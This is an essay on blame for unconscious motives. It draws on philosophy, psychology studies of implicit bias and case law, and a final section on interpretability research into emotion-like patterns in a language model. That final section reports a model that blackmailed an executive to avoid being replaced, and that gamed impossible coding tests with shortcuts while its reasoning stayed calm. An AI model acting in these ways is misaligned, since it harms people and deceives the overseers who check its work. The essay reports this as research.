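3. Chimpanzees have minimal control too, since they detect their rivals' motives and attack them. So blameworthiness must require a way of exercising control that only persons have.
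4. What is special about this way must be how persons represent reasons, not which reasons they represent.
5. Persons are persons because they can reason. So the special way of representing a reason is to have it available for reasoning, which is what Hatcher means by being conscious of it.

The third step is doubtful. Only members of a club can break its rules, but a member who breaks one by walking on the grass may walk just as a passer-by would. Similarly, it may be that only beings who can reason consciously are open to blame, but that they can be to blame for something without having reasoned consciously about it.

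Hatcher spends longer on an objection to the fourth step, drawn from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, that only persons may be able to represent *moral* reasons, even unconsciously. In Arpaly's example, a dog that chews up a child's favourite toy dinosaur has no grasp of "mine" or "favourite". Hatcher replies with a dilemma. If moral reasons involve only simple concepts such as pain, chimpanzees can probably represent them. If they involve concepts as complex as that of a principle nobody could reasonably reject, many people can't. He thinks it would be too convenient to assume that moral reasons are too complex for chimpanzees but simple enough for people.

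But many ordinary concepts, such as owing someone an apology, seem to fall in between. Ruth's resentment is about a promotion, and no chimpanzee could resent Colin for that. So her unconscious state depends on abilities that only persons have.

On Hatcher's view, Colin can still blame Ruth for being careless with the lost messages, but not for spite. When she takes a call for him, she is conscious that he needs the message, and this is a reason to put the slip where she will see it. If she doesn't, she fails to take care despite a reason she is conscious of.

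### Huck Finn, a birthday, a dog and a bad attitude

Opponents of Levy and Hatcher usually begin with examples. Arpaly's best known comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He believes he ought to hand Jim over, but can't bring himself to do it when he gets the chance. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't recognise it as a good reason and thinks he is doing wrong. She holds that praise and blame depend on the reasons that move people, whether or not they recognise them.

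Huck is a less clear counterexample to Levy than he appears. He knows that Jim trusts him and would lose his freedom if he were turned in, and these facts make it good to protect Jim. But Huck doesn't see that they count morally. Levy's thesis, as worded, seems to allow for that, although Levy sometimes requires consciousness of the moral significance itself. Hatcher adds that Huck is conscious of the feeling that holds him back, since he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up.

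Another of Arpaly's examples, in Hatcher's version, is closer to Ruth's case. A man thinks he is taking a seat near the window for the view, but he is moved more by an unconscious belief that the woman beside the other seat dislikes him. Ruth may likewise think that she is harsh about Colin's drafts because they are badly written, when she is harsh mainly because she resents him. If praise and blame depend on a person's real motive, Ruth is to blame for hers.

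In *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2008), Angela Smith argues that people are responsible for whatever reflects their evaluative judgements, because others can in principle ask them to justify it. This excludes traits such as height, which it makes no sense to ask people to justify. Her example of something people are responsible for is forgetting a friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but Smith says that what people notice and neglect reflects what they judge to be important, so the friend can sensibly ask why they forgot.

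George Sher argues instead that people can be responsible for failing to notice what they should have noticed if the failure comes from the traits and attitudes that make them who they are. In his example, Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day when she goes to collect her children from school. She spends hours there sorting out misbehaviour and unfair punishment, and forgets the dog. Sher thinks she is blameworthy even though the lapse need not show a lack of concern, since she may adore the dog. She may have forgotten it because she is so protective of her children.

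Hatcher says that Alessandra was conscious of the dog and the heat when she shut the door, and is to blame for not making sure then that she would remember. This may be so, but it seems a small fault compared with leaving a dog to suffer for hours. King and Carruthers object similarly to tracing blame back to an earlier choice. Taking a dog on errands in hot weather is not as bad as leaving it in the car, and tracing the lapse to an earlier failure to set a reminder only raises the question of why the person forgot to do that. Alternatively, Alessandra may be less blameworthy than she feels, since people often feel terrible about harm they caused by accident.

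Robert Adams goes further in *Involuntary Sins* (1985). He holds that people can be blameworthy for states of mind they neither chose nor acted on, such as unjustified anger or contempt. On this view, Ruth could be to blame for resenting Colin even if every message had reached him.

Hatcher replies to Smith and Adams by imagining a wicked neuroscientist who implants malice or indifference in someone overnight. We would hardly blame the victim for having the attitude, or for no longer thinking of friends on a Saturday afternoon. But we would be just as reluctant to blame someone who woke up with implanted *conscious* malice. The example suggests that an attitude's origin matters, but it doesn't show that awareness does. It also differs from Ruth's case, because nobody implanted her resentment.

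### What gets our attention

King and Carruthers suggest how forgetting could express what a person values. While you talk to one person at a party, your brain monitors the other conversations, and if someone across the room says your name, you notice it. They infer from this that the brain evaluates information before it becomes conscious, partly according to the person's values and goals, and that whatever seems important enough gets attention.

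King and Carruthers discuss an example of Levy's in which a woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Levy says that she knows at some level what day it is, since the knowledge guides her choice, but isn't responsible for forgetting because she can't easily bring the date to mind. King and Carruthers suggest that she did think of the anniversary unconsciously and judged it less important than her plans. If so, her husband has some reason to say that she doesn't care enough.

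But he should be careful, because the same brain system also responds to loud noises and sudden movements. A ringing phone can get her attention when an anniversary doesn't, even if the phone matters no more to her. King and Carruthers allow that pressure at work might partly excuse her, while a preoccupation with fantasy football would not. They also admit that if the relevant knowledge never became active, its absence from her thoughts doesn't show how she ranks things. In practice, we can rarely tell which of these happened.

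Their account fits Ruth's case better than it fits the anniversary. If she remembers messages from other people on equally busy days, a crowded mind doesn't explain her lapse, and she is attending to Colin's needs as if they mattered less than other people's.

### Whether anyone is conscious of an attitude

The debate so far assumes that some attitudes are conscious. An earlier paper, King and Carruthers's *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness* (2012), questioned this. Carruthers (2011) holds that we know our own judgements and decisions in the same way as other people's, by interpretation. When Ruth says to herself, "I'll give him this after lunch," she hears the words in her head, and from them and her circumstances her mind infers that she has decided to do it. She is conscious of the sentence but not of the decision. If that is true of all attitudes, a theory that makes responsibility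 depend on conscious ones implies that nobody is responsible. King and Carruthers conclude that theories of responsibility should avoid depending on conscious attitudes.

Levy (2012), in *A role for consciousness after all*, replies that how we learn about our attitudes doesn't matter. Even if we have to interpret ourselves, we reliably find out the content of many of our attitudes but not of others, and finding out changes what we do. He thinks these differences matter for responsibility.

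Ruth's case shows why this reply is sensible. Once she knows that she resents Colin, she can't carry on as before and still say "I didn't know", even though she learned of her resentment by inferring it from the tally.

Peters (2014), in *Conscious Propositional Attitudes and Moral Responsibility*, rejects Levy's reply and proposes tying responsibility to *consciously deciding* instead of to having a conscious decision. Someone might consciously weigh up two jobs and settle on one, even if the resulting decision is not itself a conscious state. This would preserve responsibility for deliberate choices, but it would not cover Ruth, who never deliberated about whether to obstruct Colin.

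### How many people Levy would excuse

Levy says his thesis implies that people are responsible less often than we might have thought, but still responsible in many cases. Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility*, accepts the thesis but argues that Levy should excuse many more people.

They agree about sleepwalkers like Parks, and about people who act on a bias they don't know they have. They disagree about people who know certain facts but don't know that those facts are influencing them. In one experiment, trainee priests on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped and groaning in a doorway. Of those in no hurry, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Levy holds the hurried ones responsible because they knew what they were doing, even if they didn't know how strongly the hurry affected them.

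Caruso gives other examples. Of people who had just unscrambled sentences containing words such as "rude" and "obnoxious", 67% interrupted a conversation, compared with 38% of people who had seen neutral words, and none of them suspected why. Israeli judges granted parole about 65% of the time at the start of a session and hardly ever by the end, and the rate rose again after a food break. Caruso says that these people, like those with an unconscious bias, give themselves a plausible reason for what they do and check only that reason against their values.

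The evidence is weaker than Caruso's argument requires. Experiments similar to the one that used rude words have often failed to replicate. Critics of the parole study have pointed out that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who seldom get parole, tended to have their cases heard just before a break. In *Conscious Will, Reason-Responsiveness, and Moral Responsibility*, Schlosser (2013) denies that research on human action undermines the assumption that people are generally responsible. Caruso himself says that nobody yet knows how often such influences affect what we do.

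Still, Caruso has found a difficulty for Levy, because some acts are wrong only by comparison with what the person would otherwise have done. The hurried priests knew enough to be responsible, since walking past a man in distress is bad whatever they would have done on a quieter day. A tired judge knows that he is refusing parole, but not that he would have granted it to the same prisoner an hour earlier. If the refusal is wrong because it is arbitrary, he is unaware of what makes it wrong. Ruth is in the same position when she marks down a paragraph that she would have passed if someone else had written it. Unfair treatment is often wrong in this way, so Levy's thesis may excuse much of it.

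### Hostility and harm

Even if everyone agreed that Colin's name activates both Ruth's resentment and her knowledge that he needs the message, and that the resentment prevails without any of this becoming conscious, they could still disagree about whether the outcome expresses her values. Levy would say it doesn't, because Ruth never had the chance to check her resentment against her values. King and Carruthers would say it reveals something about what she values. More brain scans wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what should count as a person's values. Levy (2013), in *The importance of awareness*, identifies them with attitudes the person is conscious of.

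Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without Consciousness*, thinks that many arguments that seem to be about consciousness are really about which standards to apply in a particular setting and for what purpose. That fits this disagreement, but some of the earlier disagreements are plainly about facts, such as whether unconscious attitudes can take account of a person's other values and whether Ruth's knowledge about the message was active when she forgot it.

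Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability also helps. Susan Wolf objects that merely expressing a bad quality makes a person responsible only in the superficial way that a defective tyre is responsible for a crash. Smith (2012) rejects Watson's distinction in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, arguing that there is just one kind of moral responsibility, which is being open to demands for justification. On her view, when we call someone to account, we make such a demand of a person who has violated an obligation.

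Ruth's hostility does seem attributable to her. It grew out of her own ambition and disappointment, and it is *about* Colin, so calling it a fault in her means more than calling a tyre defective. Smith would add that Colin can ask her to justify it, though she is unaware of it. That is plausible, because being asked would make her consider whether he had done anything wrong. But it would be harsh to penalise her for a resentment she had never noticed.

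Ruth owes Colin an apology for the lost messages whatever caused them, but it is harder to say whether she also deserves punishment. King and Carruthers don't think blame requires awareness, but they agree that awareness often increases it. Someone who works out which words will hurt you most is usually more blameworthy than someone who snaps the same words after a hard day. So even on their view, Ruth is less blameworthy than a colleague who knowingly threw Colin's messages away, and her manager could reasonably ask her to change how she works without disciplining her.

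### The duty to examine oneself

Colin might accept that Ruth didn't know about her resentment and still complain that she should have found out. The review in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests a similar argument on behalf of Levy's opponents: people who cared enough about equality would find and change their prejudices, so failing to do so may show that they don't care enough. But people who care a great deal about fairness may have no reason to suspect themselves. Ruth, for example, meant it when she congratulated Colin. She can't investigate every possible flaw in her character, because trying to would leave little time for anything else.

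People probably have a more limited duty to one another, which is to check when they have a reason to. That reason can come from the situation as well as from a complaint. Ruth knew that she had wanted Colin's job and would now be reviewing his work. This obviously might affect her judgement, and however kindly she felt towards him, she could have asked somebody else to read his drafts. She had a little more reason to be careful after the first lost message, and a lot more after Colin asked why he kept missing calls.

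When Ruth does check, looking inward may not help much. If her resentment is unfelt, or she has learned to turn away from painful thoughts, she will find nothing and feel reassured. According to the blog post *Mnemonic agency?*, people who want to avoid harming others through forgetfulness can also compare one memory with others, ask whether they are leaving out something relevant, and consider which interests and prejudices may be distorting what they recall. Ruth could go further by recording every message in a shared log and reviewing drafts without names on them. These precautions would protect Colin even if she never discovered what she felt.

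Levy can accept most of this. If Colin asks about the missing calls and Ruth shrugs it off, she is conscious of the facts that make her shrug wrong: something is getting lost on her desk, and it is hurting a colleague. She can therefore be directly responsible for not checking, and perhaps indirectly responsible for the messages she loses afterwards. This lets Levy blame her for negligence rather than spite, but only from the day she was warned.

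Her responsibility also depends on why she doesn't check. If she suspects the answer and avoids the question to keep thinking well of herself, she is choosing to stay ignorant. King and Carruthers note that this kind of ignorance may not reduce blame at all. If she changes the subject from habit, because thinking about the promotion hurts, she has a better excuse. That excuse gets weaker each time somebody asks her plainly and gives her a chance to look at the tally.

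## Unconscious motives in everyday blame, implicit bias and the law

When Colin learns why he has been missing calls, he will decide how angry to be without consulting a theory of responsibility. Psychologists and philosophers have studied such everyday judgments by giving people short stories that vary what a character was aware of. People's answers can't show who actually deserves blame, but Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, argues that philosophers who depart from common sense here should at least know they are doing so and be able to defend it.

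### Blame for a bias nobody noticed

In *Do theories of implicit race bias change moral judgments?* (Cameron, Payne and Knobe, 2010), 92 psychology students read about someone like John, who handles promotions at a large company. John believes in treating people equally but sometimes unfairly denies promotions to African Americans. One version said no more than that. In another, he subconsciously disliked African Americans without knowing it. In a third, he knew about his gut feeling of dislike and disagreed with it, but struggled to control it.

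Students held John less responsible when he didn't know about his dislike. When he knew about it and struggled to control it, they blamed him about as much as when they had no explanation. The version they read accounted for 13% of the variation in their answers, and for 19% when Cameron and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 92 students. These percentages are rough because only about 30 students read each version.

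Students in the second experiment also judged whether John was prejudiced deep down. Those who read about the unconscious dislike were not significantly less likely to think so, although they were less angry with him and thought he had less control. They may have been separating attributability from accountability, but a larger sample might have revealed a difference in how students judged his true self.

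Later evidence mostly supports the view that unawareness reduces blame. Onyeador, Daumeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences of attributing discrimination to implicit vs. explicit bias*, report four studies in which participants held doctors and police officers less accountable for discrimination when an article attributed it to implicit bias. In four more studies, Daumeyer, Onyeador and Richeson (2020) found the same for discrimination against women.

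But these comparisons may involve more than awareness. Slides for a physicists' journal club, SECDEI (2020), quote the articles from the first two studies, which had 273 and 299 participants. The doctors with implicit bias had "no conscious knowledge" that they were treating patients differently. The other doctors were somewhat aware of it, and thought they needed to be tough with patients to make them live healthier lives. Readers may have blamed those doctors for a deliberate policy, not just for being aware of the different treatment.

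The effect was weaker in Japan. In *How does implicit bias attribution of discrimination affect perception of perpetrator responsibility?*, Morinaga, Tabata and colleagues (2023) first asked 88 students about a restaurant manager who put women on the serving staff and men in the kitchen. The manager's awareness of the bias made no significant difference to their answers. They then asked 231 adults with work experience about a boss who kept a woman off complex projects. On a seven-point scale, support for punishing him averaged about 4.7 if he knew of his prejudice and 4.2 if he didn't. Ratings of his accountability hardly differed, at about 5.8 and 5.6.

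People also seem to expect others to know certain things about themselves. *Ignorance of racially biased decision-making is no excuse, study shows* (Clark, 2015), a University of Florida press release, describes research by Liz Redford and Kate Ratliff. Participants held people who were partly aware of the effects of their racial bias as responsible as people who were fully aware, because they thought the partly aware people should have known. The release's opening applies this to *unaware* people, but the result it describes is about partial awareness. That result would be more relevant to Ruth after Colin had asked about his missing calls than before.

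### A punch from the wrong hand

Shepherd compared the importance of consciousness with that of character. In his stories, Jim loses $100 to Larry at darts and later punches him on the nose. Some of the 166 participants in the first experiment read that Jim was violent and proud of it, with "KILL" tattooed on his fist. Others read that he was peace-loving and gave money to pacifist organisations. Jim also had a condition like blindsight, which let him respond to things on his right without consciously seeing them. Larry crept up either on Jim's left, where Jim consciously saw him, or on his right.

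The 144 participants in the second experiment read about a version of Jim who had no conscious control over his left hand, which sometimes unbuttoned his shirt while his right hand was buttoning it. Jim punched Larry with either his left hand or his right. Participants in both experiments rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that Jim acted of his own free will.

| How Jim punched Larry | Violent Jim | Peaceful Jim |
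|---|---|---|
| Seeing him | 5.64 | 5.06 |
| Without consciously seeing him | 4.17 | 4.21 |
| With the hand he controls | 5.80 | 5.37 |
| With the hand he does not control | 2.91 | 2.14 |

Consciousness mattered much more than character. In the first experiment, the effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.20 for consciousness, and character had no significant effect. In the second, it was 0.79 for consciousness and 0.13 for character. Shepherd concludes that theories which base responsibility on a person's deeper values neglect something most people consider central.

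But the size of the gap depends on the stories. A hand that undoes its owner's shirt is an extreme case, and Shepherd allows that some participants may have thought that the hand, not Jim, threw the punch. The first story had the opposite problem, since 40 of the 99 people who read that Jim could not consciously see Larry said that Jim was aware he was punching him.

Character did affect blame in the second experiment. When the uncontrolled hand threw the punch, agreement that Jim deserved blame averaged 4.23 for the violent Jim and 3.20 for the peaceful one. Shepherd suspects people wanted to blame a man they disliked. They may also have thought the punch was more his own because he would have approved of it.

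In a third experiment, 179 participants were given a story about a machine called Sal that behaves exactly like a person and either steals a wallet or returns it. They agreed that Sal acted freely when told that he had feelings and deliberated consciously (4.98), but not when told that he had no feelings and did not deliberate consciously (2.97). So they did not judge by behaviour alone. Sal either had both feelings and conscious deliberation or lacked both, so it is hard to say which mattered.

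None of these characters is much like Ruth, who does not know her own motive. Jim knows that he is angry with Larry, but he either cannot see Larry or cannot control his own hand. Cameron and colleagues' John is closer to Ruth, and his unawareness reduced blame but did not eliminate it.

### Whether implicit bias is unconscious

John is invented, but psychologists have spent decades studying people who may be like him. Implicit bias is, roughly, a tendency to unintentionally treat people differently because of their race, sex or another group membership. Caruso describes an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen in which people rated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. People considered the man better qualified whether he was the streetwise candidate or the educated one, and so presumably thought they were choosing on merit. Ruth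 may be doing the same if she criticizes Colin's drafts for whatever they lack.

Researchers usually measure such biases with the Implicit Association Test, in which a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as possible. In one round, Black faces share a key with pleasant words and white faces with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairings are swapped. If someone is quicker when white faces go with pleasant words, researchers count this as a preference for white people. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* explains that the test's validity is in dispute, partly because it is unclear whether it detects anything unconscious.

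Adam Hahn and colleagues addressed that question in 2014 by asking people to predict their results on five such tests, each about a different pair of social groups. The predictions were quite accurate. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 exact replications that Hahn ran or closely supervised. The average correlation between a person's predictions and results was 0.56 after a correction, where 0 means guesswork and 1 means a perfect match. It was 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online.

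This shows that people can tell which groups they will be more biased against, but not that they know how biased they are. Goedderz (2023) notes that the same participants underestimated and mislabelled their results, and that people are often surprised by their results.

They might also be working out their scores from their past behaviour instead of looking inward. A man who knows that he crosses the road to avoid certain people can predict his score without sensing any attitude. The philosopher Jules Holroyd similarly distinguishes observing one's bias in one's behaviour from introspecting it. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that people can't observe their behaviour on a test they haven't taken. That is true, but they have had years to observe their behaviour elsewhere.

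Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found that people's own predictions were better than those of randomly chosen other participants, so they were not relying only on what everyone knows about stereotypes. But people could still have inferred their scores from their own conscious opinions. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* tested this in eight experiments with 6,794 people. The researchers shifted people's conscious and implicit attitudes towards something in opposite directions, then asked them to predict their implicit attitudes. On average, the predictions followed the conscious attitudes. Individual predictions were also much less accurate when the two attitudes conflicted (0.11) than when they agreed (0.38).

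This is good evidence that people mostly infer their implicit attitudes, at least towards things they have only just learned about. They may have more direct access to attitudes they have held for years. Whether people infer their attitudes or access them directly may not matter much for blame, because if they can work out that they are probably biased against a group, others can reasonably expect them to take care. Across six studies in Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases*, asking people to predict their scores made them more willing to acknowledge bias.

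People can know about an attitude without knowing when it affects them. An interviewer may know that he is less comfortable with older applicants but not realize that this is why he has just marked one down. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick argue that if "implicit" means unconscious, psychologists should not equate implicit bias with bias on tests like Hahn's.

### Associations and beliefs

If an implicit bias is only an association, it is like the link that makes people think of pepper when they hear "salt". It makes no claim about anyone, so it would be odd to ask people to justify it. The belief that women are bad at leading, however, is a false and insulting claim about them. Some philosophers, including Eric Mandelbaum, think that implicit biases are unconscious beliefs with this kind of content. Levy takes a position in between. He calls implicit biases "patchy endorsements", which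 have some content and respond to some evidence, but much less consistently than beliefs do.

*Biased by our imaginings*, which proposes that biases are unconscious imaginings, points out that people aren't necessarily more to blame for a bias if it is a belief than if it is an association. On Mandelbaum's view, people automatically believe whatever they represent to themselves as true or false, and only afterwards reject some of it. Nobody could be at fault for the automatic believing, and it is hard to see how anyone could reject a belief they didn't know they had.

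So content seems to matter more for attributability than for accountability. The belief that women can't lead is better evidence of how someone views women than a mere association is, but it may be no easier to get rid of. Brownstein (2015) argues in *Attributionism and Moral Responsibility for Implicit Bias* that behaviour affected by implicit bias typically reflects on who someone is as a moral agent.

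Levy also gives a reason to be careful with the survey results. In the blog post *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he suspects that people asked about implicit attitudes imagine unconscious *beliefs* instead, which would make their intuitions unreliable. His next post, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, recommends choosing a theory of responsibility first and then applying it. This is reasonable if he is right about what people imagine, but philosophers usually test theories of responsibility against intuitions too.

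### Intention, motive and sleep

Criminal courts generally distinguish a person's intention from their motive. A man who poisons his brother's tea to kill him is guilty of murder whether he does it for the inheritance or out of jealousy he would sincerely deny. The motive may help to prove that he did it, and may affect his sentence, but the jury can convict him without knowing what it was.

An unconscious wish is more of a problem when it is supposed to supply the intention. Suppose Ruth knocks Colin's laptop off a desk, apparently by accident, and a psychoanalyst says she unconsciously wanted to break it. In England, criminal damage requires intention or recklessness, and since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, recklessness has meant being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The analyst's theory wouldn't show that Ruth was aware of any risk. But judges have sometimes interpreted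 awareness broadly. In *R v Parker* (1977), a man lost his temper and broke a public telephone by slamming down the handset. He said he hadn't thought about damaging it, but the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because he had closed his mind to an obvious risk.

A defendant who pleads automatism makes a more basic claim, that he was not acting voluntarily at all. After Kenneth Parks attacked his parents-in-law in his sleep, the argument in court was partly about what kind of acquittal he should get. The prosecution said that sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind", which would have meant a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity and possible detention. In *R v Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected that argument and upheld his outright acquittal. A year earlier, in *R v Burgess*, the English Court of Appeal had treated a sleepwalker's violence as insanity. The two courts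 agreed that a sleepwalker does not act voluntarily but classified the cause differently, which affects whether a court can do anything to protect the public afterwards.

Parks had no apparent reason to hurt his in-laws, which made his claim that he was sleepwalking easier to believe. Evidence that he secretly hated them would have made a jury more suspicious. But if he really was asleep, the attack would have been involuntary even if hatred caused it. Ruth, who was awake, couldn't use this defence.

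### Criminals who feel guilty first

Freud described a stranger kind of unconscious motive in 1916. Some of his patients told him they had once committed theft, fraud or even arson. He concluded that they had done these things *because* they were forbidden. He thought they already felt guilty without knowing why, and a crime brought relief by giving them something definite to feel guilty about. He compared them to children who misbehave to get punished and are calm afterwards.

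The philosopher Richard Wollheim discussed these offenders in *Crime, Punishment, and 'Pale Criminality'* (1988), whose title uses Nietzsche's name for them. They are a problem for anyone who justifies punishment as a deterrent, because the prospect of punishment may be part of what attracts them to crime. They are less of a problem for a court deciding whether they are guilty, since a thief who steals from unconscious guilt still knows that the money isn't his and means to keep it. Even Levy could hold him responsible for the theft, because the thief is conscious of what makes it wrong.

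It is much harder to show that such people exist. Someone might feel relieved after stealing because the tension was over or nobody caught him. A judge who relied on Freud's theory to send a thief for treatment would need better evidence than the thief's relief.

### Lawrence on unconscious racism

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered a test for police recruits that Black applicants failed far more often than white ones. The Court held that this difference alone did not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The applicants also had to show that officials had a discriminatory purpose.

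The legal scholar Charles Lawrence argued in *The Id, the Ego, and Equal Protection* (1987) that searching for a conscious purpose misses much of the racism in American life. He gave two explanations of how racism could be unconscious. The first, a Freudian one, is that people who have learned that racism is wrong keep their own racist feelings out of awareness. The second is that people absorb stereotypes from their culture without anyone stating them, so the stereotypes seem like plain facts. The second explanation is the safer basis for his argument because it doesn't depend on repression.

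Lawrence proposed that judges should consider the "cultural meaning" of what officials did. In one of his examples, Memphis had closed a street at the edge of a white neighbourhood, mainly affecting Black drivers from the area next to it. A judge would ask whether people would see the barrier as having a racial meaning, instead of trying to discover what the officials were thinking. If people would see it that way, the court would examine the decision as strictly as if the officials had openly considered race.

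The great advantage of Lawrence's test is that nobody has to read an official's mind. But people's interpretation of a barrier is only indirect evidence of why officials built it, and Black and white residents may interpret it differently. The Supreme Court has not adopted the test.

### Liability without a verdict on character

British employment law goes further than the constitutional rule Lawrence criticised. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits treating someone less favourably because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Employment Statutory Code of Practice* (2011) explains that such treatment is unlawful whatever the employer's motive and whether or not it is conscious.

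The House of Lords had already taken this view in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999). Mr Nagarajan, who had previously brought race discrimination claims, was turned down for a job. The tribunal thought the interviewers' mark for his articulacy was absurdly low, and concluded that his earlier claims had influenced them, consciously or not. The Lords held this was enough for liability. An employer could sincerely believe that race had nothing to do with a decision and still be wrong.

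Under the Act, once there are facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination occurred, the employer has to show that it did not. The tribunal therefore doesn't need introspection or a brain scan to find an unconscious attitude. An interviewer's sincere denial is evidence, but so are the marks. Ruth's friends reason in much the same way when they compare Colin's messages with everybody else's.

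Colin could not use the Act against Ruth if she treated him badly only because he got the job she wanted, since being a successful rival is not a protected characteristic. He could use it if the real reason was his race, even if she didn't know that. The tribunal would have to decide *why* she treated him badly, but not whether she endorsed her reason or could have discovered it. It would mainly consider whether he had suffered unlawful treatment and what would put it right.

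Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. An employer that can't justify the rule is liable, whether or not the tribunal finds a hidden attitude. But if the employer didn't mean to discriminate, the tribunal must consider other remedies before it awards compensation.

The firm would normally be liable for Ruth's discrimination at work too, even if it didn't know about it or approve of it, unless it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. Nobody would think her attitude to Colin was the firm's, but the firm can compensate him and change its procedures while Ruth and her friends are still arguing about what she feels.

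## Attributing goals and emotions to AI systems whose reasoning is opaque

Ruth's friends have to infer her resentment from lost messages and harsh comments because they can't look inside her head. Researchers can get more direct evidence about AI systems. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers can record the numbers it computes as it does this, change some of them, and see what it writes instead.

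The numbers are hard to interpret, though, and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer may leave out what is driving their behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) mentions experiments in which researchers added a biased hint to a question. The models acted on the hint, but their written reasoning never referred to it.

This looks like Ruth's situation in that something influences behaviour without appearing in what the model writes. But nobody has established that a language model feels anything, so the distinction between felt and unfelt emotions may not apply to it. For AI, it is more useful to distinguish states that are described in a model's output from states that aren't.

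### Finding a pattern for desperation

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something like emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had reason to expect it from how models are trained. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of human writing, and predicting what an angry customer will write next is easier if the model can tell that the customer is angry. They then train the model to play an assistant character. They can't specify the character's behaviour for every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

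The researchers looked for the patterns as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding".
2. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, each about a character who feels that emotion.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity for each emotion, skipping the start of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
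4. From each average they subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about desperation, for example.
5. They removed the main ways in which the model's activity varied when it read emotionally neutral text.

A pattern found this way might respond only to emotional words, so the researchers varied only the dose in a message from someone who reports taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less active just before the model's reply.

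They then tried steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, to see how its behaviour changes. The model chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by an average of 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point rise would mean that the model picks an activity about 77% of the time instead of half the time.

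Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotion" to mean emotion-like behaviour caused by an internal representation of an emotion concept. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

### Blackmail and composed cheating

Anthropic had already tested whether its models would resort to blackmail in a fictional office. The model plays an email assistant called Alex. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair.

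Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the "desperate" pattern first became active as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. The pattern became active again as the model wrote its reasoning, and spiked when the model noted that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Anthropic never released that version, and the released one rarely does this.

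*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse. But Anthropic describes steering with each pattern separately. If the 72% comes from changing both at once, it doesn't show how much desperation contributed on its own.

The results for other emotions make it less likely that steering just disrupts the model. Moderately increasing the "angry" pattern led to more blackmail, but increasing it a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail. People who are furious or fearless make similar mistakes, so the patterns seem to affect behaviour in ways that fit their names.

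In a second set of tests, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate method could. It could still pass the checks by cheating. In one run, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the checks, and subsided once the shortcut had passed. Adding the "desperate" pattern made cheating more common, and adding the "calm" pattern made it less common.

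When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and its text was full of outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the reasoning read as composed and methodical.

These composed runs are the closest parallel to Ruth, and in one way the evidence is better than anything her friends have, because they can't turn up her resentment and count the messages. But the researchers added the extra desperation themselves, much as the hypnotist supplied the aim that Freud's patient carried out. The steered runs show that such a state can affect behavior without leaving a trace in the text. To find out how often it does, we would need to know how many unsteered runs combine a strong "desperate" pattern with calm wording.

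Calm text also isn't a denial, since even an angry programmer doesn't usually mention the anger in the code. To get the sincere denial that Díaz requires, researchers would have to ask a model in this state whether it was desperate, and have some reason to trust the answer.

### Whose desperation it is

The "desperate" pattern became active for both the executive's pleas and the assistant's own predicament. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, objects that representing an emotion is not the same as having it, because a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. Human writing contains the relations between fear, anger and shame, and a model trained to predict that writing could learn them without having any emotions.

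Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree. They compare the model to an author and Claude to a character it is writing. An author can write a desperate character without feeling desperate. But a fictional character can't send emails, whereas a model with access to a real email account can send the executive a real threat. Calling the desperation fictional doesn't make it less useful for predicting what the model will do.

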